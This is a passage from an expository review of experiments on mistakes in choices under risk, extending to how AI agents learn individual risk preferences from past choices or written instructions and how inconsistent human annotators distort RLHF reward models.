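The fall does not mean that their choices got worse. Cautious people who make fewer slips will take the safer gamble more often, even when the riskier one pays more on average. But their choices should then fit their own utility functions better. Spicer and colleagues estimated a function for each person, and the fit did not clearly improve in either experiment. They used one function for all the rounds, however, so this test would miss people whose taste for risk changed between rounds. Fatigue could also explain the fall. People who are bored after 150 questions can save effort by looking only at the worst outcomes, which would also make them more consistent.

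Hey found in 2001 that most people became more consistent over five rounds, though individuals differed a lot. Other experimenters have repeated Allais-type questions or let people revise their answers. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) review these experiments in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* and conclude that reconsidered choices tend to fit expected utility better.

That conclusion is compatible with people drifting towards simple rules. Someone who always takes whichever gamble is less likely to pay nothing will never show the Allais pattern. In the common-ratio problem she takes the sure 3,000 pounds and then the 25% chance of 3,000, and in the ticket example she takes B and D. These choices satisfy independence, but she would choose the same way if the larger prize were a million pounds.

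Feedback might teach people more than repetition alone. Spicer and colleagues gave none, so their experiments cannot show whether it would have helped. But feedback from a single outcome can mislead. An 80% chance of 4,000 pays nothing one time in five, so someone might avoid it just because they were unlucky once.

### Arguments for and against an axiom

In 1968 MacCrimmon gave people decisions that were likely to produce violations of several axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*). Someone who changes her answer may have seen an error, or may simply be embarrassed in front of an expert.

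In 1974 Slovic and Tversky instead gave people arguments on both sides. In the ticket example, the argument for independence is that tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever option you choose, so you should base your decision on the other 34. The argument against it is that those tickets matter, because in the first choice they help to make 2,400 pounds certain, and in the second nothing is certain. Few people changed their answers after reading such arguments. The study had only 29 participants, who made imaginary choices, but Humphrey and Kruse repeated it to modern standards in 2024 and also found that violations persisted.

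A researcher can also show people a conflict between their choices without arguing about it or naming an axiom. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, a survey about retirement savings, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked for the same decision in different forms. For example, a 20% chance of 4,000 pounds is the same as a 25% chance of receiving an 80% chance of 4,000. Someone might choose the 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000, but prefer a sure 3,000 to the 80% chance of 4,000 at the second stage of the two-stage form. When respondents saw both forms together, they revised their choices, on average, towards what independence requires.

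The two methods require people to accept different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Slovic and Tversky's. A person can see that two descriptions give the same chances and still reject the argument that a shared column of tickets should not matter.

### Choosing the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them that they had broken any. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles paying up to $30. They could let the rule determine their choice or choose for themselves. For instance, if a participant accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule implied that she would choose A over C, and the experimenters could pay her according to that implied choice.

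The participants then answered 33 questions, many of which had produced violations in earlier experiments. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Wanted it | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
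| The best of three options stays best when another is removed | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Replacing a part that both gambles share leaves their order alone | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Give the same answer when a question is repeated | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
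| **All** | **about 85%** | **468** | **47%** | **13%** | **37%** |

In the remaining 3% of conflicts, people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. Economists call the first rule in the table "independence of irrelevant alternatives" and the fifth, which the ticket example tests, "branch independence".

The 47% depends heavily on the mix of questions, since dominance produced two fifths of the conflicts. With each rule weighted equally, people changed their choices to fit the rule in about 57% of conflicts. People who accepted a rule were also no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who did not accept it, a difference that could be due to chance.

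Most of these students seem to have reversed their answers by accident. 85% of them accepted a rule of always giving the same answer to a repeated question, and when they saw that they had broken it, they usually corrected themselves. Someone who wants a 70% chance of gamble A, like the deliberate switchers that Agranov and Ortoleva studied, should not want such a rule.

To check whether people would accept any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as "if A beats B and B beats C, choose C over A". People accepted only about 11% of these opposite rules. When they had accepted one and broken it, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%.

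A second experiment, with 500 people online, gave less support to independence. People who broke it changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, but people who had accepted the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that rule just as often. Revisions towards independence are therefore poor evidence that people saw their original choices as mistakes.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data, allowing for some people having contributed many conflicts. They found that, when revising, people favoured the usual rule over its opposite only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For some other rules, the comparison was unlikely to detect a difference because the opposite produced so few conflicts (seven for repeated questions). The result for independence is more informative, because the online experiment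 had hundreds of conflicts. Bayle and his coauthors also ran a new experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and confirmed the original pattern with smaller effects.

### Reasons for breaking a rule

A diagram of coloured circles gives people no reason to break a rule, so Herweg and colleagues chose gambles in which people might break one to avoid regret. In one question, a random draw decided which column would pay.

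| Option | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Option 1 dominates option 2. Both have a 20% chance of €30, but option 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and option 2 only 38%. But someone who takes option 1 misses out on €30 if the draw picks the last column, which is the largest regret either option can cause.

Herweg and colleagues tested four rules with 237 people in Bonn. They left out the absurd opposites, called each rule a "choice assistant", and let everyone review all the choices to which a rule applied, whether or not they had broken it. The share of people who initially accepted a rule ranged from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and correcting her choices, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still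 breaking it. Of the 240 cases that met either definition, about 70% were intentional.

That figure probably includes people who did not firmly intend to break a rule. Someone who turns down the assistant because she likes choosing for herself, and then leaves all her answers unchanged because she is tired, counts as an intentional violator. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method has the opposite bias, because it excludes anyone who rejected a rule from the start. When Herweg and colleagues also excluded these people, the intentional share fell from 45% to 13% for dominance and from 91% to 63% for branch independence. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments therefore comes from whom the researchers counted, and neither overall figure is a good estimate of how many violations are mistakes.

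### Stakes, time and displays

The evidence that higher stakes make choices more consistent is weak, although they might make people think harder. Paying students did not reduce the reversal rate in Camerer's study or eliminate the preference reversals in Grether and Plott's. Oprea's higher-stakes participants were better at distinguishing gambles from riskless mirrors, but they were students, while the lower-stakes participants were an online sample, so the stakes may not be the reason.

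Nielsen and Rehbeck separately tested a different incentive by charging some participants $1 to choose for themselves instead of letting a rule choose. These participants accepted rules slightly more often, so they had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last. Using payments to encourage people to accept rules may therefore tire them before they finish revising.

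Giving people time to reconsider can reduce some errors. Crosetto and Gaudeul reported in 2023 that revisions reduce the attraction effect, in which people like an option more when it appears beside a similar but worse one. But slower answers are not always more consistent. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who changed their choices to fit the independence rule took 28 seconds on average to first click, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. People chose their own pace, so this comparison does not establish the effect of giving everyone more time.

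How a researcher displays the gambles can matter more than stakes or time. In Herweg and colleagues' main experiment, 124 of the 237 participants chose a dominated option at least once, and only 41 of them later corrected themselves and accepted the dominance rule. Another 112 people saw the same gambles as simple lists, with the payouts in increasing order, and none of them chose a dominated option. The list makes dominance easier to see, but it also hides which outcomes occur together, so it may have removed thoughts of regret as well as confusion. With the simple lists, most of the clear violations of the other three rules were still intentional.

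A researcher could also show each gamble's average payout, which saves people the arithmetic. But this may suggest that they ought to choose the gamble with the higher average. In Enke and Shubatt's experiment, a hint about what economists had chosen changed people's answers. It is safer to offer the average only on request, or to compare people who see it with people who do not.

### A revision procedure

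In one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's examples, a woman sees three gambles: black has a 20% chance of $10, grey has a 40% chance of $6, and white has a 20% chance of $7. She picks black. Later, when white is not available, she picks grey over black. White has the same chance of winning as black but a smaller prize, so it should not affect her choice between the other two. The researcher could proceed as follows.

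1. Ask each question several times, mixed with others, to see whether the conflict is stable.
2. Have her fill in the chances and payouts of each gamble, and correct any misunderstanding.
3. Describe the rule, with a reason for it and a reason against it, and ask whether she wants to follow it.
4. Show her two choices side by side. Let her pick black both times, pick grey both times, or keep both answers, and ask again whether she wants the rule. Make her answer actively, so that doing nothing does not count as a decision.
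5. Ask for her reasons.
6. On another day, ask similar questions with new amounts and no reminder of the rule.

Suppose she picks grey both times and explains that black had looked good only because it was obviously better than white. If she also prefers grey on the later day, the researcher has good evidence for grey. The rule does not favour grey, since picking black both times would satisfy it equally well. Similarly, someone who took B and C in the ticket example could satisfy independence by switching to A and C or to B and D, and the second revision would make her seem much more cautious than the first. The researcher should therefore record what she changed and why, as well as whether she is now consistent.

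If she wants to keep both answers, the researcher should not force her to choose between them. He can still predict what she will do in each situation, but he has no single ranking of black and grey to act on.

### How revision can mislead

People may revise their choices to please the researcher. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants rejected most of the absurd rules, so they were not agreeing with everything. But Benjamin and his coauthors objected that participants had no encouragement to reject the sensible rules, and that absurd rules can make sensible ones look better by comparison. The procedure therefore includes a reason against the rule. Slovic and Tversky's participants had such reasons and mostly kept their answers.

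Some people also seem to care more about being consistent than about which gamble they get. In the online experiment, people who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. For people who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. One participant in Nielsen and Rehbeck's research wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and that they had used the rule to settle them. This is reasonable when two gambles seem about equally good, but the revised choice is then weak evidence that the person prefers one of them.

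People can also confidently keep a mistake. Among Nielsen and Rehbeck's students, 90% wanted to obey dominance, yet they left about half of their dominance conflicts unresolved. Few people have a reason to want a smaller chance of the same prize, so many of the students probably did not see how the rule applied. Explaining the rule may not help someone who misreads the gambles, so the researcher should first check whether the person understands them and try a clearer display.

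Finally, a revised choice may not last, and it may not reflect any thought. Suppose a woman prefers the same gamble in two equivalent questions but independently picks the other by mistake 20% of the time in each. She will contradict herself in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of such pairs. If a researcher picks out those pairs and asks both questions again, her answers will agree 68% of the time, even if he explains nothing. If he does explain the conflict, he could wrongly credit the explanation with this improvement. To measure the explanation's effect, he should ask some people the same questions again without showing them the rule or the conflict.

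Participants revised each conflict only once, in a session of about an hour in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and about 90 minutes in Herweg and colleagues', so neither experiment can show whether they would have made the same choices a week later. If the woman goes back to choosing black whenever white is present, the researcher should not assume that her revision was right and her later choices are mistakes. He can show her the conflict once more and, if her answers still change, treat her preference between black and grey as uncertain.

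## Passing risk preferences to an AI system

A person may want an AI agent, here a language model that acts on her behalf, to choose between gambles. She can describe her preferences in writing or show the agent some of her past choices. She may find it hard to put her attitude to risk into words, and her past choices will include slips and contradictions.

### Describing preferences or showing choices

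Ellis and Huang compared the two methods in the September 2026 version of *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Each of the 267 participants made 13 choices between gambles, wrote an instruction telling an agent how to choose for them, and made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, predicted a participant's new choices from either the first 13 choices or the instruction. The match rate is the share of these predictions that were right.

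| Type of question | Number | Match rate from past choices | Match rate from instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 99% | 95% |
| Allais-type ("behavioral") | 6 | 70% | 66% |
| Hard | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| **All** | **13** | **74%** | **71%** |

The Allais-type questions tested for the common-ratio effect and related effects. For one set in the first part, Ellis and Huang used the same proportions as Kahneman and Tversky's problem. They set the chance of the larger prize at 80% and then divided both probabilities by four. In the second part, they used different proportions and replaced the sure prize with a 95% chance, so the agent could not just repeat a participant's earlier answers.

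With no information about the person, the agent got 65% right. Past choices added 9 points and instructions added 6. Two past choices from the Allais-type or hard questions were enough to match the average instruction. Two from the easy questions raised the match rate to 68%, which is surprising because nearly everyone answers those the same way, so the answers give almost no information about one person's taste for risk. Part of the gain from past choices may come from the agent seeing how people in general answer such questions. Showing it somebody else's choices would test this.

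Ellis and Huang also fitted an expected-utility model with logit errors to each participant's first 13 choices. It correctly predicted 75% of the new choices, not significantly different from the agent's 74%, and prospect theory did about as well. The agent therefore used the choices competently, but no better than a standard method whose estimates are easier to inspect. The agent and the expected-utility model made the same prediction 80% of the time, which implies that both were wrong in roughly 15% of cases. Participants may have slipped in some of those cases, and asking the same questions again would help to show how many.

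### Why the instructions did worse

The participants' instructions averaged 239 characters. Ellis and Huang also had Claude describe each participant based on her first 13 choices, and its descriptions averaged 1,546 characters. An agent that read Claude's descriptions predicted 73% of the new choices, almost as many as an agent that saw the 13 choices themselves. Participants used words such as "highest" and "chance" far more often than Claude, which more often wrote "expected" and "value".

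Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty expressing their preferences in text. Claude's descriptions show that text can convey preferences, but Claude was summarising choices it could see. The participants may not have known what pattern their choices followed, or may have had no settled preference to describe. Past choices also have an advantage because they are in the same format as the test. Someone who is more cautious in direct choices than in other decisions will show this in her past choices, but may not think to mention it in an instruction about risk.

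People differ in how well they instruct an agent even when they all want the same thing. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), had people write instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota. Without a deal, the seller could get $18,000 from a dealer and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their agents got a larger share, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. Participants' personal characteristics, which the agents had no access to, explained about 17% of the variation, and the wording of the instructions explained about 63%. Better models made little difference. Since the experimenters had set the goal, this variation cannot come from different tastes,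 whereas the variation in Ellis and Huang's experiment could.

Ellis and Huang's participants were harder to predict if their choices showed Allais-type patterns. The first part gave each person four chances to show one, in either direction. A quarter of participants showed none, about half showed one or two, and the rest showed three or four. The fitted match rates changed as follows:

| Patterns shown | From past choices | From instruction |
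|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 77% |
| Four | 68% | 61% |

Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from expected utility have more complicated preferences to explain. Someone who follows expected utility only needs to describe how she values money, while someone who follows prospect theory also has to describe how she treats probabilities. But noise can produce these patterns too. A participant who tossed a coin for every answer would show two of the four patterns on average, and her choices would be impossible to predict. Noise explains why both columns fall, but it does not so easily explain why the instructions column falls more. That difference modestly supports Ellis and Huang's interpretation.

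### Knowing which method works better

The participants also decided which of the two agents would choose for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted their choices better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most (82%) picked an agent they thought would do at least as well as the other. Those who picked the agent with their instruction believed it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate.

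Thirteen test questions are too few to establish which agent is better for a particular person. The two agents disagreed on 25% of questions, so about three answers usually decided the comparison. Past choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, instructions did for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Given the disagreement rate and average match rates that Ellis and Huang report, chance would produce a similar split of about 48%, 30% and 22% even if past choices were the better guide for everyone by the same small margin.

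The real split therefore does not show that more than a quarter of people would do better with an instruction. The participants also picked agents nearly as well as they could have. Someone who always picked the agent with the past choices would have been right in 62% of the cases without a tie (46 of every 74).

Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar match rates. GPT's match rate was 71% when it used its own descriptions of the participants and 74% when it used Claude's, so the lower rate came from how GPT wrote the descriptions rather than how it used them.

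The two models also treated conflicting information differently. Ellis and Huang gave each model both the past choices and the instruction, and looked at the questions where these had separately led it to different predictions. Claude followed the instruction in 67% of these cases and GPT in 49%. Ellis and Huang relate this difference to how the companies train their models, but the models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot identify the cause. The difference does mean that adding a badly written instruction to the user's past choices could make some agents less accurate.

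### What a match rate measures

A match rate of 74% is better than it looks, because the person's own later choices, which it is measured against, also vary. The experiment did not repeat any question exactly, so nobody knows how often participants would have given the same answer twice, but earlier experiments allow a rough estimate. If people reversed their answers to the 11 harder questions as often as Spicer and colleagues' participants did, even a perfect model of each person could get at most about 91% of all 13 right. With the reversal rate that Camerer found, the limit would be about 83%. Past choices added 9 points to the baseline, which would be about a third of the possible improvement in the first case and half in the second.

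A higher match rate is also not always better for the person. Random slips do little harm, because always picking gamble A gives an agent the highest match rate with someone who picks A 75% of the time. Systematic mistakes do more harm. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents chose the worse marble lottery when the description hid that it was worse, so an agent would match their choices most often on that question by choosing the worse lottery for them.

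A researcher could improve the test by repeating some of the new questions to see how often participants make the same choice twice, which would give a ceiling for how often the agent could be expected to match them. The researcher could also ask participants to reconsider the questions on which the agent disagreed with them. If a participant sees both options side by side and prefers the agent's choice, the original mismatch should not count as the agent's error.

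### Learning from choices without slips

Simulated people avoid this difficulty, because the researcher knows exactly what they want. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, gave GPT-5, Gemini and Claude the choices of simulated customers and asked them to recommend what each customer would like best in 25 new problems. Each problem was a budget to divide between two accounts, one of which would pay out on a coin toss. The customers followed a theory of disappointment aversion:

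U = w × u(larger amount) + (1 − w) × u(smaller amount), with w = 1/(2 + β)

If β is zero, w is 50% and the customer follows expected utility. If β is 0.9, the larger amount gets a weight of 34%. If the customer's utility for money is the square root of the amount, a 50% chance of $30 is worth $7.50 to them when β is zero and about $3.57 when β is 0.9.

Stronger ordinary risk aversion could lower it by the same amount, so it takes choices at several prices to tell the two apart. Suppose a dollar in one account costs 1 token and a dollar in the other costs 1.5. The expected-utility customer with the square root buys 2.25 times as many dollars in the cheaper account. The customer with a β of 0.9 buys the same number in each, and keeps doing so until dollars in the more expensive account cost 1.9 times as much.

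In the April 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5 needed five past choices to come within 5% of the best allocation, on average, for a customer with typical preferences. Seeing 125 choices did not improve its recommendations. It learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion. For customers with low risk aversion who disliked disappointment, it kept recommending a nearly equal split at prices where they would have preferred a different one. Gemini learned best about customers with strong disappointment aversion, while Claude learned both kinds of preference across most of the range.

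Three simple machine-learning methods also learned both from the same choices, so they contained enough information and GPT-5 failed to use it. This failure matters little for the typical customer, whose β of about 0.1 changes w only from 50% to 48%. It matters more for people who strongly dislike the worse outcome, such as some insurance buyers.

The simulated customers never made mistakes, but real people do. When GPT-5 had only one past choice to go on, it sometimes followed that choice so literally that it put almost the whole budget into the more expensive account, which is worse than doing the reverse whatever the customer's attitude to risk. If that choice had been a mistake, an agent that did this would have repeated the mistake in every new problem.

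### Models that overestimate people's rationality

A model may also misinterpret choices because it starts with wrong assumptions about how people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models, the newest from 2024, to predict people's choices in 9,831 questions from the Peterson dataset. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were closer to what people did.

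Some of this gap comes from the method. A model that reasoned step by step gave the same answer every time, so it in effect predicted that everyone would make the same choice, when people's choices varied. But the results were similar when Liu and colleagues asked instead for the proportion of people who would choose each gamble. The dataset also exaggerates people's irrationality, because participants did not have to pay their losses.

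In a second experiment, models and people saw someone choose among sets of objects and inferred how much she liked each object. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so an agent can seem to understand people very well and still make the same mistake they do.

An agent that assumes people choose between gambles without error can mistake noise in their choices for preferences. Suppose a woman values a 50% chance of $30 at $7.50, but takes a sure $6 instead in four out of ten repeats. If the agent sees her take the $6 once, it will conclude that she values the gamble at less than $6. It may then turn down gambles that she would have liked.

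*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that in choices between a gamble and a sure amount, newer models themselves stay closer to expected value than some older ones do.

| Model | Took the gamble when its expected value was higher | Took it when its expected value was lower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% |
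| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% |

When the expected values were equal, GPT-4o mini took the gamble 57% of the time. The four newer models were slightly cautious, taking it 26–38% of the time. Reasoning seems to make models more sensitive to expected value. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), when models reasoned before answering, they switched much more sharply from the sure amount to the gamble around the point where the two options had equal expected value.

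The evidence is mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a wide range of tasks from psychology and economics. They found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, and more rational answers mainly to questions about beliefs.

A model that maximises expected value in its own choices could still predict that people will not. There is less evidence about how well recent models make such predictions. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), GPT-5 had difficulty estimating how ordinary, imperfect players would do, which fits Liu and colleagues' result. In one consumer-choice experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language models set up to answer as particular people predicted less than 60% of those people's choices, and did not reproduce the attraction effect that the people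 showed. *SimBench* (2025), which combines 20 datasets of human answers, suggests one reason. Training models to follow instructions made them better at predicting answers on which most people agree but worse where people's answers vary, and attitudes to risk vary a great deal.

Developers can correct the bias by training a model on people's actual choices between gambles, as in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025). This would give an agent a better starting point, but the agent would still need to learn how a particular person differs from others.

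### Risk tolerance in investment advice

People who ask a language model where to invest their savings already tell it their risk preferences, usually in a few words. According to *One Size Fits None* (2026), the models' recommendations depend mostly on the client's own rating of her risk tolerance and too little on her age, income and need for ready cash, which determine how much she can afford to lose. By contrast, *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that the recommended share of equities was only 2.1 percentage points lower for people who mentioned risk preferences. That figure is an average over everyone who mentioned them, so a large decrease for cautious clients and a large increase for bold ones could partly cancel out.

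Clients who don't state a risk preference get the model's default. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), Llama's answers tended towards low risk, while Gemini's were moderately risky and GPT's moderately aggressive. GPT's answers also varied the most. All three models' answers changed when they were told to respond as a particular kind of investor, but by different amounts.

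Kim and colleagues recommend that if small changes in the prompt alter the advice of an adviser built on a language model, the adviser should ask the client for more information or fall back on a conservative recommendation. The client's answers need the same check because, as *One Size Fits None* points out, investors overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses. An agent that followed each new rating would buy shares when they were expensive and sell them after they had fallen.

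## Training AI on human comparisons

An agent that chooses for one person can learn from that person's own choices. Developers of language models that serve millions of people rely instead on paid annotators, who compare pieces of text rather than gambles. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the same logit rule that economists apply to gambles. It usually assumes that annotators choose with the same precision on every question, which can lead developers to undervalue whatever is hard to judge.

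### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three steps.

1. An annotator reads a request and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, to predict these picks. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

   P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The developer adjusts the scores to make the annotators' picks as probable as possible, then trains the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

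As Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Human Preferences Flip*, the ideal result of the third step is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/λ)

where λ is the size of the penalty. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula.

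The formula in step 2 is the logit rule with a precision of 1. Choosing 1 is harmless because it only sets the unit for the scores. But assuming the same precision for every pair of answers and every annotator is questionable.

### Mistaking difficulty for lack of value

Suppose that in each of two pairs, one answer is better by 1 unit of true value. In the easy pair, the worse answer ignores half of the request, and 95% of annotators choose the better one. In the hard pair, the worse answer has an error deep in a long calculation, and only 65% choose the better one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show how to convert these shares into scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better answer.

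| Pair | True gap | Picked the better answer | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 95% | ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 |
| Hard | 1 | 65% | ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 |

The developer concludes that avoiding the first mistake matters almost five times as much as avoiding the second. More annotators would not help, since they would only make the estimates of 95% and 65% more precise.

The error carries over into the trained model. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training and the penalty λ is 1, it will give the better answer 95% of the time in the easy case and 65% of the time in the hard one, the same rates as the annotators. Halving λ raises these rates to 99.7% and 78%.

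In both pairs the better answer still gets the higher score, but the scores can rank answers wrongly when an answer is better in one way and worse in another. Suppose an answer has a clear layout, which adds 1 unit of value and is as easy to judge as the first pair, and a subtle error, which subtracts 1.5 units and is as hard to judge as the second. Its true value is 0.5 units lower than that of a plain, correct answer. If the scores for the two features are added together, the reward model scores it 2.94 − 1.5 × 0.62 = 2.01 higher than the plain answer, and training will favour clear layout over correctness.

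A share of 65% can also arise when people want different things, even if nobody finds the question hard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about more specialised topics than other users and prefer more technical answers. If the people who write the requests also judge the answers, a reward model may learn that everyone who asks a specialised question wants a technical answer. The developer cannot detect this from the comparisons alone, particularly because often only one person judges each pair.

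### How consistent annotators are

Few researchers have asked the same person to compare the same two AI answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which participants compared two answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. One answer used stored information about the person, and the other did not. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance. Saying "about the same" the second time also counted as inconsistent, so participants may have switched to the other answer in fewer than 32% of comparisons.

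Developers also use such comparisons to teach AI systems moral judgments, so Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran a longer test in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The second of two experiments had 82 participants and included the same six pairs twice in every session. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three "easy" pairs and people to be divided on three "controversial" ones. The average participant gave their own more usual answer about 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on the controversial ones. Given how much participants varied, two answers by the same person to a controversial pair would agree about 81% of the time.

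| Experiment | What people compared | Two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer | Gambles | 68% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | AI answers | 68% |
| Spicer and colleagues, first experiment | Gambles | 81% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, controversial pairs | Kidney patients | About 81% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, easy pairs | Kidney patients | About 99% |

These rates depend on which questions the researchers chose, so the table does not show that people judge text as inconsistently as they judge gambles. But an annotator's answer does not reliably predict what the same person would say next week. Participants in the kidney study were also asked to confirm each choice before it took effect. They went back less than 2% of the time, so asking people to confirm an answer detects little of this instability.

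Some judgments of text are more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then later rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality because the annotator does not have to decide how much each difference matters.

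Two people can also disagree with each other without either making a mistake. In *TaP* (2025), annotators agreed on which of two answers was better nearly 80% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), they agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. According to *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the instructions lowers agreement between annotators, even when they confirm that the task is the same.

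### Whether inconsistent annotators change the result

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have no settled preference to report. They analysed two public datasets in which people rated answers from 0 to 100 instead of comparing them. In one, PRISM, some annotators rated the same answer more than once. One gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers classified 44 cases in which such ratings differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the annotator had no real preference, mostly because the content gave no reason for one. Because they selected only cases with these differences, the 25 do not show how often annotators lack a preference.

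In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and in 17% of cases an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Removing people at random would also change some close verdicts, so inconsistency does not explain all of these changes. But the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points higher than the other half's. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes judgments towards leniency and so does not simply average out as noise.

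Carelessness could produce the same pattern, as it did with price lists. Random ratings between 0 and 100 average 50. If careful people give a set of harmful requests an average of 80, someone who answers at random 40% of the time will average 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. In that case, removing the inconsistent annotators brings the result closer to what people think. Alternatively, a filter for consistency may simply favour severe judges, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such filtering produces better reward models.

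### How far the results about gambles apply to text

Applying the results about complex gambles to judgments of text is an inference. Enke and Shubatt could measure complexity because questions about expected value have a right answer. A researcher cannot calculate the value of an essay or list its advantages and disadvantages as payouts on a hundred tickets.

The kidney experiment offers some support. Participants were less consistent on pairs that they found difficult and took longer to judge. In two of the three easy pairs, one patient was at least as good as the other on every feature. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life rather than 20 and had one more elderly dependent, while the second had waited two years longer and would be able to work 30 hours a week rather than 10. In Shubatt and Yang's theory, such opposing advantages make a choice hard. However,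 the controversial patients may have seemed about equally deserving, so the experiment cannot separate difficulty from closeness in value.

The evidence from text is thinner. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared AI answers to programming requests. Some said afterwards that when the answers were very long, they skimmed parts and relied on rules of thumb. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, agreement between people was 58%, 52% and 58% for arguments with small, medium and large differences in score. If closeness in value were the main source of disagreement, agreement should have risen steadily as the difference in score grew. But a language model assigned the scores, so they may not reflect what people found persuasive.

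None of these experiments keeps the difference in quality fixed while making the comparison harder. Harder comparisons of text probably produce more errors, because harder choices between gambles, phone plans and payments at different dates do. The size of the effect is unknown, and the coefficients of Enke and Shubatt's index do not apply to text. Text may also produce consistent errors, which are a worse problem than noise. An annotator who can't spot a subtle error will miss it every time she sees the answer, and if the wrong answer is also better written, most annotators may prefer it.

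### Setting the precision for each comparison

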